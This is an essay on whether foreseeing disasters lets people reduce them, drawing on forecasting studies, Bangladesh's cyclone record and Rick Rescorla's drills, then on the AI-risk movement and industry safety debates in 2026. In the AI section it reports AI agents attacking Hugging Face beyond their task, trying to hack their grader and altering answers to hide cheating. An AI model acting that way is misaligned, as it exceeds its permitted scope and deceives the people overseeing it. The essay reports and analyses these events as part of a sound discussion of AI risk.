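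In 2007 the US government began a programme to improve hurricane forecasts, and errors in predicted wind speed, which had been falling by 0.4% a year, began to fall by about 3% a year. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Molina and Rudik estimate that this faster progress cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The programme's whole budget from 2009 to 2019 was about $250 million, so by this estimate the saving from one average hurricane was eight times the budget. An earlier version of the paper put the saving at $5 billion, so the dollar figure is best treated as rough.

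Nobody records everything that households spend on plywood, petrol and motels, so the dollar figure also depends on the researchers' assumption that people choose the precautions that minimise their expected total costs. A sceptic about foresight would dispute this, because whether people respond so sensibly is part of the question. The comparison of damage between counties does not need this assumption, so it is better evidence that forecasts help.

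### The price of one degree

Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, used a similar method to study deaths. They matched every recorded death in the mainland United States from April 2005 to July 2017 with the county's temperature and the forecast from the day before. They compared days that were equally hot or cold but had different forecast errors.

Forecast errors had the largest effect on days when forecasters expected a 24-hour average temperature above 30°C. For each degree the forecast was too cool, 0.073 more people per 100,000 died over that day and the next five. In a city of ten million, that is about seven deaths. Forecasts that were too hot had no measurable effect on deaths. On freezing days the pattern was reversed, and deaths rose when the forecast was too warm.

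Accuracy is valuable because forecasts that are one degree too hot don't save lives to offset the deaths caused by forecasts that are one degree too cool. Forecasters therefore can't save lives by exaggerating every heatwave. If errors of one degree in each direction are equally common on very hot days, they cause an average of (0.073 + 0.002) / 2, or about 0.04, extra deaths per 100,000.

Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving forecast errors would save 2,200 lives a year. They value the improvement at $2.1 billion a year after subtracting what people would spend or give up to act on the better forecasts. That is about a tenth of the value they put on the lives alone. Even for something as routine as hot weather, then, the cost of protection offsets most of the value of a better forecast.

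People do seem to act on these forecasts. Their electricity use and how they spend their time both change with the forecast. In an interview for Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), Shrader gave the example of someone who puts off gardening or sport. He added that health workers check on vulnerable people before a heatwave and need time to organise these checks.

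For *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*, Shrader, Thies and colleagues (2026) surveyed professional forecasters. The median answer was that errors in day-ahead temperature forecasts would fall by about half by 2100. That would cut deaths on hot days by 18%, and faster progress would cut them by 25%. Only 11 of the 48 forecasters gave usable numbers, and the main projection assumes that people will respond to forecasts as they do now. Thies told Columbia SIPA that people might come to rely so heavily on an excellent forecast that its rare mistakes would do more harm.

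Most people who hear that tomorrow will be dangerously hot can manage every step from prediction to safety on their own. They know the date, staying indoors is usually cheap, and they need nobody's permission. (Outdoor workers may need their employer's.)

### Good news and bad news about the monsoon

Farmers in India need much longer notice because they have to choose their crops before they know when the monsoon will arrive. A three-week delay has cut cotton yields by about 7% to 11%. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in 250 villages in the southern state of Telangana, with five farmers in each. They randomly chose some villages to receive a forecast of the monsoon's arrival about 40 days in advance, offered insurance in others, and left the rest as a comparison group. The forecasting method had been right to within a week in each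 of the previous ten years.

The researchers had first asked the farmers when they expected the rain. The monsoon was forecast to arrive around the average date, which was bad news for farmers who had expected it early and good news for those who had expected it late.

| What the farmer had expected | What the forecast meant | Change in farm investment, compared with similar farmers in villages without a forecast |
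|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | Bad news | Down by 0.08 standard deviations, small enough to be chance |
| An average monsoon | No news | No change |
| A late monsoon | Good news | Up by 0.31 standard deviations |

Farmers who heard good news cultivated more land, spent more on it, and were much more likely to plant crops for sale. Those who heard bad news cultivated less land. The difference in farm investments between the two groups was far too large to be chance. Some farmers who heard bad news may also have turned to other work, since they ran 43% more businesses outside farming, but only 14% of all the farmers had such a business, so this increase could be chance.

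Across all the villages that received a forecast, food consumption per person was 7% higher than in the comparison villages. An overall index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant by the usual standard. Burlig and colleagues point out that this is slightly more than half the effect of a large irrigation scheme, at a much lower cost.

The farmers who heard good news and invested more did not earn higher farm profits. Floods hit many of the villages in early July, and the forecast covered only when the rain would start, not how much would fall. Among farmers who escaped the floods, profits rose for those who had heard good news and fell for those who had cut back. Farmers whose farm profits fall can still be better off if they put the money and labour to better use elsewhere.

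The experiment shows clearly that farmers seize an opportunity they had not expected. The evidence that they retreat from a danger, which is more relevant to disasters, is weaker, perhaps because an average monsoon was only mildly disappointing to farmers who had been optimistic.

### Money before the flood

Some people believe a forecast of disaster but cannot afford to act on it. In July 2020, the UN's World Food Programme tried to solve this by paying very poor families along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh before a flood. Under rules it had agreed beforehand, staff began telephoning families to check their details when forecasts gave a better than even chance of extreme river flow ten days ahead. They released the money when the five-day forecast put the river 0.85 metres above the official danger level. The agency sent 23,434 families 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' spending on food,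 mostly in the few days before the river peaked. In 2019, similar aid had arrived 100 days after that year's flood peaked.

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, compared these families with others on the same lists who had not been paid. The agency had hired only one mobile-payment company, bKash, so families who used a competitor or whose bKash account was inactive got nothing. Three months later, children in the paid families were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. The paid families had also lost fewer possessions. In a later survey of some of the families, recipients were 62% less likely to report having gone a whole day without food during the flood.

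The recipients were more likely to buy food in advance and to move relatives and animals to safety. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports increases of 12% for evacuating people and 17% for evacuating livestock. The earlier version also reported a smaller reduction in days without food, 36% instead of 62%. Staff did not tell families during the calls that a flood was coming, so the payment itself may have served as a warning.

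This was not a randomised trial. The two groups had similar housing and access to mobile payments, and the small difference in schooling did not explain the results, but the researchers had no data on income or wealth before the flood. A family that keeps its account active may also be better organised in other ways.

The comparison also cannot fully separate the benefits of foresight and money. The unpaid families had received no aid when the researchers surveyed them at three months, so the study shows only that early money was better than no money yet. To isolate the value of the forecast, researchers would have to give both groups the same amount, one before the flood and one after it, and follow them until any difference faded. *The importance of being early*, the working paper by Pople, Hill and colleagues, came closer to this by reporting that receiving the money one day sooner near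 the flood's peak improved welfare. The abstract of the published article no longer includes that result.

### Why cyclones kill fewer people in Bangladesh

Bangladesh's most impressive success has been in protecting people from cyclones. In November 1970, when the country was still East Pakistan, a cyclone killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people. Another killed about 138,000 in April 1991. Cyclone Sidr, which was about as strong, killed roughly 3,400 in November 2007, although the population had grown. Cyclone Amphan killed 26 people in Bangladesh in May 2020, but its centre came ashore in India.

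Better forecasts cannot be the whole explanation, because people had some warning even in 1970. According to a survey after that storm, more than 90% of people in the area had known a cyclone was coming, but only about 1% took refuge in strong buildings. Most had no such building nearby, and the official danger signals confused many who heard them. In 1991 forecasters again gave warning, but a very large number of people still died.

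After the 1991 cyclone, Caroline Bern and colleagues asked what had happened to 1,123 people in 45 groups of houses. Almost 22% of those who had not reached a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who had reached one survived. The sample was not random, and the people who got to a building may have lived closer to one or been better able to run, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The coast had only a few hundred purpose-built shelters at the time, but more than 2,000 by 2007.

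In 1972 the government and the Red Cross set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, whose volunteers go from house to house with flags and megaphones, telling people what to do when a cyclone is forecast and helping them to the shelters. It had more than 40,000 volunteers when Sidr struck. Embankments kept out some of the sea, though Sidr's surge broke or overtopped many of them. Better roads made shelters easier to reach in time. Sidr was also less dangerous in some respects than the 1991 cyclone. The geographer Bimal Kanti Paul, who studied why Sidr killed comparatively few people, noted that it came ashore near low tide and that the Sundarbans, a vast mangrove forest, absorbed some of its force.

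Cyclone Nargis hit the Irrawaddy delta in neighbouring Myanmar in May 2008, six months after Sidr, and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. India's weather service had warned the Myanmar government days earlier, but the delta had hardly any shelters and the government did little to move people. The disaster again shows that an accurate forecast may achieve little without shelters and volunteers. The comparison with Sidr cannot isolate their effect, however, because the delta was also lower and less accustomed to severe cyclones.

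In 2012, Ubydul Haque and colleagues reviewed Bangladesh's record and credited warnings, shelters, evacuation plans, embankments, replanted forests and public awareness, without saying how much each contributed. There may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose warnings reach 90% of a coastal population but the shelters have room for only 5%. Even with a perfect forecast, the shelters can protect at most 5%. If the country then builds enough shelters for 80%, it can protect up to 80%, and the improvement seems due entirely to the new shelters. But if warnings had reached only 10% of people in time, the same shelters would have protected only about 10%.

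### Rick Rescorla's drills

Someone who foresees a disaster can also save other people but die in it. Rick Rescorla, a Vietnam War veteran, was head of security for the bank Morgan Stanley in the South Tower of the World Trade Center. According to James B. Stewart's biography *Heart of a Soldier* (2002), Rescorla and a friend, Daniel Hill, had concluded by about 1990 that terrorists could drive a truck bomb into the underground car park. The building's owners did not act on the warning, and in February 1993 terrorists detonated a truck bomb there, killing six people.

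Rescorla then expected another attack, perhaps from the air. He recommended that the firm move to New Jersey, but its lease ran until 2006. He could hold evacuation drills on his own authority, so he held them several times a year, timed them, and made senior executives take part, though some resented the interruptions.

On 11 September 2001, a plane hit the North Tower at 8:46. An announcement told people in the South Tower to stay at their desks. Rescorla ignored it and sent Morgan Stanley's employees down the stairs, encouraging them through a megaphone. When the second plane hit their building at 9:03, many were already out or well on their way down. Of about 2,700 employees, 13 died, including Rescorla, who had gone back up to look for anyone left behind.

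He probably saved far fewer than the 2,700 lives often credited to him. Most of the firm's offices were between the 44th and 74th floors, and the plane struck above them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which investigated the disaster for the US government, found that more than 99% of the people below the damaged floors in the two towers got out. Most of them had never taken part in his drills. The firm's tower stood for 56 minutes after the impact, long enough for most people to walk down. An early, orderly start probably helped the slowest employees and left more room on the stairs for people from higher floors. That head start would have mattered far more if the tower had fallen sooner.

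His foresight also gave him a chance to escape. He reached an open staircase with time to leave, but chose to use that time to help other people.

Moving the firm to New Jersey would have protected everyone, including Rescorla, but it was expensive and he could not say when an attack would come. The drills would also have helped in a fire or another bombing.

### What the successes have in common

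Most of these dangers recur. Rescorla was preparing for a second attack on the same building, and Bangladeshis, Floridians and Indian farmers face their hazards repeatedly. People usually had enough time to act, from one day for a heatwave to 40 days for a planting season. Many had practised a response, or at least agreed on one. Somebody could give the order, and the precautions were usually easy enough to repeat after a false alarm.

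The studies directly tested only a few of these conditions. Molina and Rudik, and Shrader and colleagues, both compared more and less accurate forecasts. Burlig and colleagues compared people with and without a forecast, and Pople and colleagues compared people with and without money. The studies show that accuracy, access and cash make a difference where the other conditions are already more or less met.

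Lead time has come closest to being tested. Shrader and colleagues also examined forecasts made up to six days ahead and found that longer notice affects deaths too, but that each extra day has a smaller effect. The working paper on Bangladesh found a benefit from paying people one day sooner. Neither result can be used to determine how much notice is enough for a different danger.

The evidence on whether people keep taking cheap precautions after false alarms is only indirect. About 18% of federal money for hurricane protection goes to counties where the wind turns out to be too weak to do much damage, and the spending continues. The cost-loss model predicts that people should accept some such waste when the possible loss is large. But no study here varied the price of the same precaution between people and then counted how many kept taking it after a false alarm. Molina and Rudik found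 that overestimating the wind in forecasts slightly reduced damage, but they warn against deliberate exaggeration because people may stop trusting forecasts and because unnecessary precautions have costs the study did not measure.

The evidence that rehearsal and authority help comes from comparing a few cases. Rescorla could order an evacuation, while the head of Colombia's geological survey could only recommend one for Armero. In Bangladesh, the World Food Programme left officials less to decide by agreeing in advance to release money when a forecast passed a certain level. Donors had no such rule when forecasters warned of famine in Somalia, and they waited. These contrasts are persuasive, but the cases differ in many other ways, including how much money was involved and whether an armed group controlled the area.

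Repetition may look more important than it is, because researchers need repeated events to measure whether foresight helped. Molina and Rudik could measure the value of forecasts only because 31 hurricanes had struck hundreds of counties, some with better forecasts than others. A danger that occurs once allows no such comparison, so the best-documented successes would involve recurring events even if foresight worked just as well against rare ones. Recurrence does help people learn which warnings to trust and correct plans that failed last time. Bangladesh had warnings in 1970 and 1991, but it took both disasters and years of building before a warning was enough to get most people to safety.

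## Have the people who foresaw danger from AI been able to reduce it?

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have to act on a prediction alone, because nobody would be left to learn from the event. Bangladesh, by contrast, could build shelters after one cyclone and use them in the next. Some people have been trying to prevent extinction from AI for more than twenty years.

People who foresaw danger from AI made three separate predictions: that AI would become very powerful, behave dangerously, and cause a catastrophe. By December 2026, the first had come true, the second had come true on a small scale, and the third remained open.

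AI can now do much of the work of building its successors. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

The dangerous behaviour also appeared in 2026. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that a more capable swarm with the same aims could do catastrophic damage. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who pioneered the methods behind modern AI, told the United Nations in September that agents had also altered their answers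 to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Early in the year, he had told the publication Transformer that several concerns had been only theoretical until recently (*Yoshua Bengio*).

The third prediction is harder to judge because most people who make it give a probability rather than a date. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In September he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He added that the risk from current models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which might arise once AI systems improve themselves.

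A 10% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. Someone who gave equal odds to that view and to the view that there is no danger would still be 49.7% sure of the 10% view after a year without a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore almost no evidence against Hubinger's figure. But his figure is a personal estimate, and the dangerous behaviour of 2026 does not establish it either.

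### What a sceptic took back

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a Vox journalist, went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He expected to hear about malaria nets, but most people he met wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article warning that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people.

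In *The AI people have been right a lot* (April 2026), Matthews wrote that he had been extremely wrong to assume that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding to it. He now thinks these institutions are worse at predicting the future than he supposed, or less interested in trying. He also admits he was biased against anything that sounded like futurism.

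Matthews also cites more recent forecasts. In 2024 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, which seemed far too high at the time. When Matthews wrote, the actual figure was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion, so the forecast was too low by at least a fifth.

Matthews's retraction concerns the first prediction, that AI would transform society. He praises the people he met for being open to that idea, and says that they disagreed, then and now, about how dangerous AI was. His sample is also skewed towards people who did well, since he names three people from the conference who became influential and does not remember everyone else he talked to. He mentions that an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, had a much worse record. He also now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds a good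 deal of work on AI safety.

### Could anyone in 2013 have known what to do?

Two years before that conference, Luke Muehlhauser was already asking whether a correct forecast about AI would be any use. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe. Even if AI was likely to arrive later in the century, he asked, how could anyone know what to do about it so far ahead? He feared that narrowly targeted actions might fade away, miss their mark or backfire. He and a researcher, Jonah Sinick, looked for precedents, and Muehlhauser (2013) published their emails as *Can we know what to do about AI?*

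They found some good forecasts but no clear case of a forecast guiding useful action decades in advance. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and by Muehlhauser's account he came within 2°C. But Arrhenius greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to be good for humanity. Sinick pointed out that people who acted on the whole forecast would have burned more fuel and made matters worse. (Most people ignored it.)

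A 1975 report on American nuclear power, led by Norman Rasmussen, anticipated several details of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which made it look promising. But the report ran to 21 volumes, so a reader could probably find something in it that resembled almost any later accident. It also estimated one accident with core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Three Mile Island happened after about 500 combined years of operation, when the estimate implied only about a 2.5% chance of such an accident, though the report had not covered reactors of that type.

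Sinick was harder on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people might program machines in ways that caused destruction before anyone could stop it. Sinick thought the warning too vague to test. It looks more accurate now that AI agents have attacked a website while trying to get a good score. Wiener was more specific about jobs. He expected automation to cause an economic crisis far worse than the Great Depression, and tried to persuade trade unions to resist it. Some factory workers lost their jobs in the early 1960s, but no such crisis followed.

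Sinick treated *The Limits to Growth* (1972) much as Matthews treated AI. At first he dismissed the book, partly because its authors were young, and considered the matter closed. Then he read most of it and was impressed. Its main claim was that if resource use kept growing exponentially, society would probably collapse by 2100. But the book made no policy recommendations, so even a reader who believed it would have had to work out a response alone.

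The search was far from complete. Sinick never got to asteroid defence and barely looked at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Still, MIRI's worry in 2013 was reasonable, and events over the next thirteen years were a much better test of it.

### What the early worriers built

The people Matthews met did find things to do. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal parts produce its answers. Amanda Askell shaped Claude's character. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which studies technical AI safety outside the big companies.

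Others created organisations that check the companies' work. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who also worried about AI early on. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei says organisations like it should place evaluators inside AI companies. Bengio, who began worrying much later, founded LawZero to build AI that will not scheme against its users. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, according to his essay *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026).

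None of this would exist in its present form if everyone had waited until 2026 to take AI seriously, because research fields, like flood walls, take years to build.

It is much harder to say how far all this has reduced the danger. A company that sells AI has its own reasons to want a product it understands and that behaves well, so it might have paid for some of the same research anyway. Nobody can yet count the disasters averted the way one can count people who reached a cyclone shelter. On the danger that worries him most, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one.

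### Did they help to build what they feared?

Unlike a warning about a flood, a warning about a technology can hasten the danger by interesting people in building it. Elon Musk spoke about the danger of AI at the 2015 conference and helped found OpenAI later that year. The blogger henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026) that people who feared AI at the time hastened its development in three ways.

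The first was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and Amodei helped to invent as a way to align AI. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Language models of that period mostly continued whatever text they received until this training turned them into assistants that millions of people wanted to use.

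The second was the discovery of scaling laws, which describe how a language model predictably improves as its makers increase its size, training data and computing power. This predictability meant that a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a larger model with much less fear of wasting the money. Amodei acted on this at OpenAI. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 chips. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes, Amodei wanted to use all of them for one new language model, although many colleagues doubted that it would work and some preferred to go more gradually.

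The third was Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 as a safer alternative. It became one of the two leading AI developers. henryaj adds that American efforts spurred on a Chinese company, which has released a model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's at a fraction of the price.

Human feedback and scaling laws clearly made AI more useful and less risky to invest in. It is less clear that Anthropic started the commercial race, since by henryaj's own account the company had Claude in private preview before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

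#### Szilard's two plans

henryaj compares these people to the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1933 Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and could make a bomb. He patented the idea, kept the patent secret, and later urged colleagues not to publish related work. Once he feared that Germany was building a bomb, he did the opposite and pressed the American government to build one first. henryaj thinks that people who feared AI should have tried Szilard's first plan before his second, since it is not obvious that anyone else was about to pour millions of dollars into language models.

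Neither plan went well for Szilard. Secrecy required everyone who might make the same discovery to agree to it, and in 1939 a team in Paris published its results despite his appeal. The second plan produced a bomb, as Szilard had foreseen, but he had overestimated Germany, the rival that was his reason for building it. Germany surrendered in 1945 without even a working reactor. That summer Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender, but the petition did not prevent the bombing.

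In 2013, Sinick thought Szilard's secret patent was a poor precedent for AI because Szilard, a Jewish refugee from the Nazis, didn't need much foresight to see whom to keep it from. A researcher deciding in 2017 whether to publish a training method had no such obvious enemy.

#### Would someone else have done it?

The usual reply to the backfire argument is that others would have built powerful AI anyway. henryaj admits this may be true. Computers were getting cheaper, several companies were working on language models, and the profits were large enough to attract people who had never worried about extinction.

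But even if somebody would have built AI eventually, the people who worried about it may have made it arrive sooner, leaving less time for safety research. Whether that matters depends on what people would have done with the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, much as one cannot learn human psychology from bacteria. On that view, speeding up AI by two years in 2020 did little to reduce the amount of useful safety research. Bengio, by contrast, now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the warnings much earlier.

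A simple sum shows what the two sides would have to settle. Write s for the factor by which the worriers' safety work changed the risk of catastrophe, and h for the factor by which their haste changed it. Then:

New risk = old risk × s × h

Suppose safety work multiplied the risk from AI by s, and the people who foresaw the danger also multiplied it by h by speeding up AI's arrival. They reduced the risk overall if s × h is below 1. If safety work cut the risk by a quarter, s is 0.75, and they reduced the overall risk as long as h is below 1.33. If AI would have arrived on the same day without them, h is 1 and they reduced the risk. If h is equally likely to be 1 or 1.5, the average of s × h is about 0.94, a slight improvement. If safety work cut the risk by only a tenth, the same odds give an average of 1.125, which means they increased the risk. Nobody has measured s or h, so confident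 claims in either direction go beyond the evidence.

### Anthropic's defence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning behind Anthropic's founding. He argues that if a careful company succeeds, its rivals will copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

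One recent event supports him. On 12 September 2026 he promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), years after Anthropic began setting its example. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all banned military uses of their AI, gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. (Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that let customers build in their own safety controls, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities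 grow* (2026).)

Anthropic also weakened the example it had set. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that the company's 2023 policy, which promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, might have forced it to pause while its competitors carried on. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Amodei writes that the company would still stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This safeguard is weaker than the old one because it depends on the company changing its mind when it would have the most to lose by stopping.

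### What the warnings of 2026 achieved

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and left the industry. He wrote in a post that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up shares he would have received two months later.

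Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to win would eventually make it do so. He thought his colleagues saw the danger clearly but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe from AI is 10% if every company races, 5% if they all slow down, and still 10% if only one slows down. Every company would prefer that they all slow down, but none can bring that about by slowing down alone. To get from prediction to safety, each needs the others to agree.

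Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that included China. Altman and Musk supported him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was right but the details needed work. Coxon may have contributed, but the reasons Amodei gave were the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI had begun to improve itself. When Mrinank Sharma, another Anthropic safety researcher, resigned in February and warned that the world was in peril, no such call followed. A warning may have more effect when people have just seen a smaller version of the danger.

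The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were unenthusiastic. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China, as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

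OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. By November, according to Amodei, evaluators had started work inside Anthropic, a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry, and the United States was setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also proposed a law to limit how fast AI can improve itself. These steps are real, but most are voluntary or only proposed, and he still described a full stop as neither possible nor desirable.

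Analysts told the Associated Press that the companies also stood to gain from such warnings, which made them look responsible just before they sold shares to the public and let them help write their own rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as the use of AI in war. These motives make the companies' warnings harder to trust, though the companies could still be right about the danger.

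Others who foresaw danger wanted more, and in October 400 scientists, including Bengio, called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement whose final sentence begins "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories included Nobel laureates, people who want AI to slow down and people who want it to speed up. They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of lobbying for rules that served its own interests. Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

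The next day, Anthropic's shares began trading after an offering that raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The statement had clearly not deterred enough investors to make much difference to the offering.

### Leave, stay or build something else?

Bengio has asked people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He now thinks that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of releasing its next model. He told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier. In his October essay, he says he used to play down the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe, because he needed to believe his life's work could do no harm.

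He accepts that there are good reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Hubinger has stayed, while publicly agreeing with much of what Coxon said. The choice depends partly on how easily the company could replace the person who leaves. It can probably replace one researcher who trains its models, so a quiet departure would hardly slow it down. Someone who would report a serious problem and refuse to be talked out of it may be harder to replace, and if everyone like that leaves, the remaining staff may be less careful. If many people leave at once, however, the company loses skills that it cannot easily recover, and LawZero or a similar organisation gains them.

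Bengio's advice therefore works better for a group than for one person. An individual can still follow it without sacrificing too much, but most people who foresee danger from AI have no similarly bearable option that is likely to make a difference. Someone who does not work in AI can support a law or give money to research, but cannot move away from a superintelligence as they could from a floodplain.

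### A danger with a remedy ready

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a warning that was much easier to act on. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government, but they did not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They promised to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, starting with the most critical ones, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

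The newer standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Cryptographers designed them to resist quantum computers, which could break much of the older cryptography if anyone built a large enough one. They foresaw a different attacker, but their precaution also works against this one, just as buses would have helped evacuate New Orleans whether its levees broke or overflowed.

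| What has to go right | Slowing down AI | Replacing weak cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| People trust the prediction | Experts disagree widely about the risk | Two companies found weaknesses separately, and the government took them seriously |
| They know when to act | Nobody knows the date of the danger | Nobody knows when an attack might come, but the companies have set a deadline |
| An act would help | Probably, if researchers use the extra time well | Replacement standards already exist |
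| They can afford it | Companies risk losing revenue and their lead | Organisations pay to update their systems |
| Others agree | Rival companies and governments have to join in | Each organisation can start alone, though both ends of a connection must support the new standard |
| They carry it out | Nobody has tried it on this scale | Engineers know how, but there are a great many systems to change |

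The companies had not finished moving to quantum-safe security, and many other organisations may be slower. The remedy also depends on a forecast that the mathematics behind the new standards will hold up. In the same week, Anthropic published an algorithm that in theory weakens the mathematics behind two of them. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reported that the algorithm works only for keys far larger than anyone uses, but that it lowered the company's long-term confidence in that branch of mathematics. Other results published that day raised the company's confidence in a related branch, which could become a fallback.

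The companies followed Szilard's first plan by keeping their methods secret. They did not expect the secret to last, and quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, according to DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027*. Secrecy is more useful here than it was to Szilard because it only has to last until people have changed their systems.

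### Why nobody can collect on extinction

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who fear AI to invest according to their predictions. He seems to be asking why they aren't betting on doom if they really expect it. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that the investment advice he hears from them is mostly optimistic. They gave him two suggestions that would have paid well, to buy shares in the chip company Nvidia, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic, which he did not.

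His explanation is that their view has two parts: AI will become transformative, and it may then cause human extinction. An investor can profit from the first part but not the second. In a hypothetical example, one person holds $100 of AI shares, while another has $100 in cash and sells $100 of the same shares short.

| What happens | Chance | Value of the shares | What the short seller has |
|---|---|---|---|
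| AI disappoints and the shares halve | 30% | $50 | $150 |
| AI succeeds and the shares triple | 50% | $300 | A debt of $100 |
| AI causes extinction | 20% | Nothing anyone can spend | Nothing anyone can spend |

If anyone survives, the shares are worth $206 on average and the short seller is on average $6 in debt. If the chance of extinction doubles to 40% and the other two chances fall in proportion, both averages stay the same, so someone who comes to think extinction is twice as likely has no new reason to sell.

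Prediction markets have the same defect. In a comment on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a reader asks why people would bet real money on extinction when they could not collect if they were right. Few people will, so the market price will understate the chance of extinction.

Fear of extinction should still affect how people save. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, argue that people have less reason to save if they expect either to be dead soon or to be much richer. Lenders would then demand more interest. In a standard simplified model:

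r = ρ + h + γg

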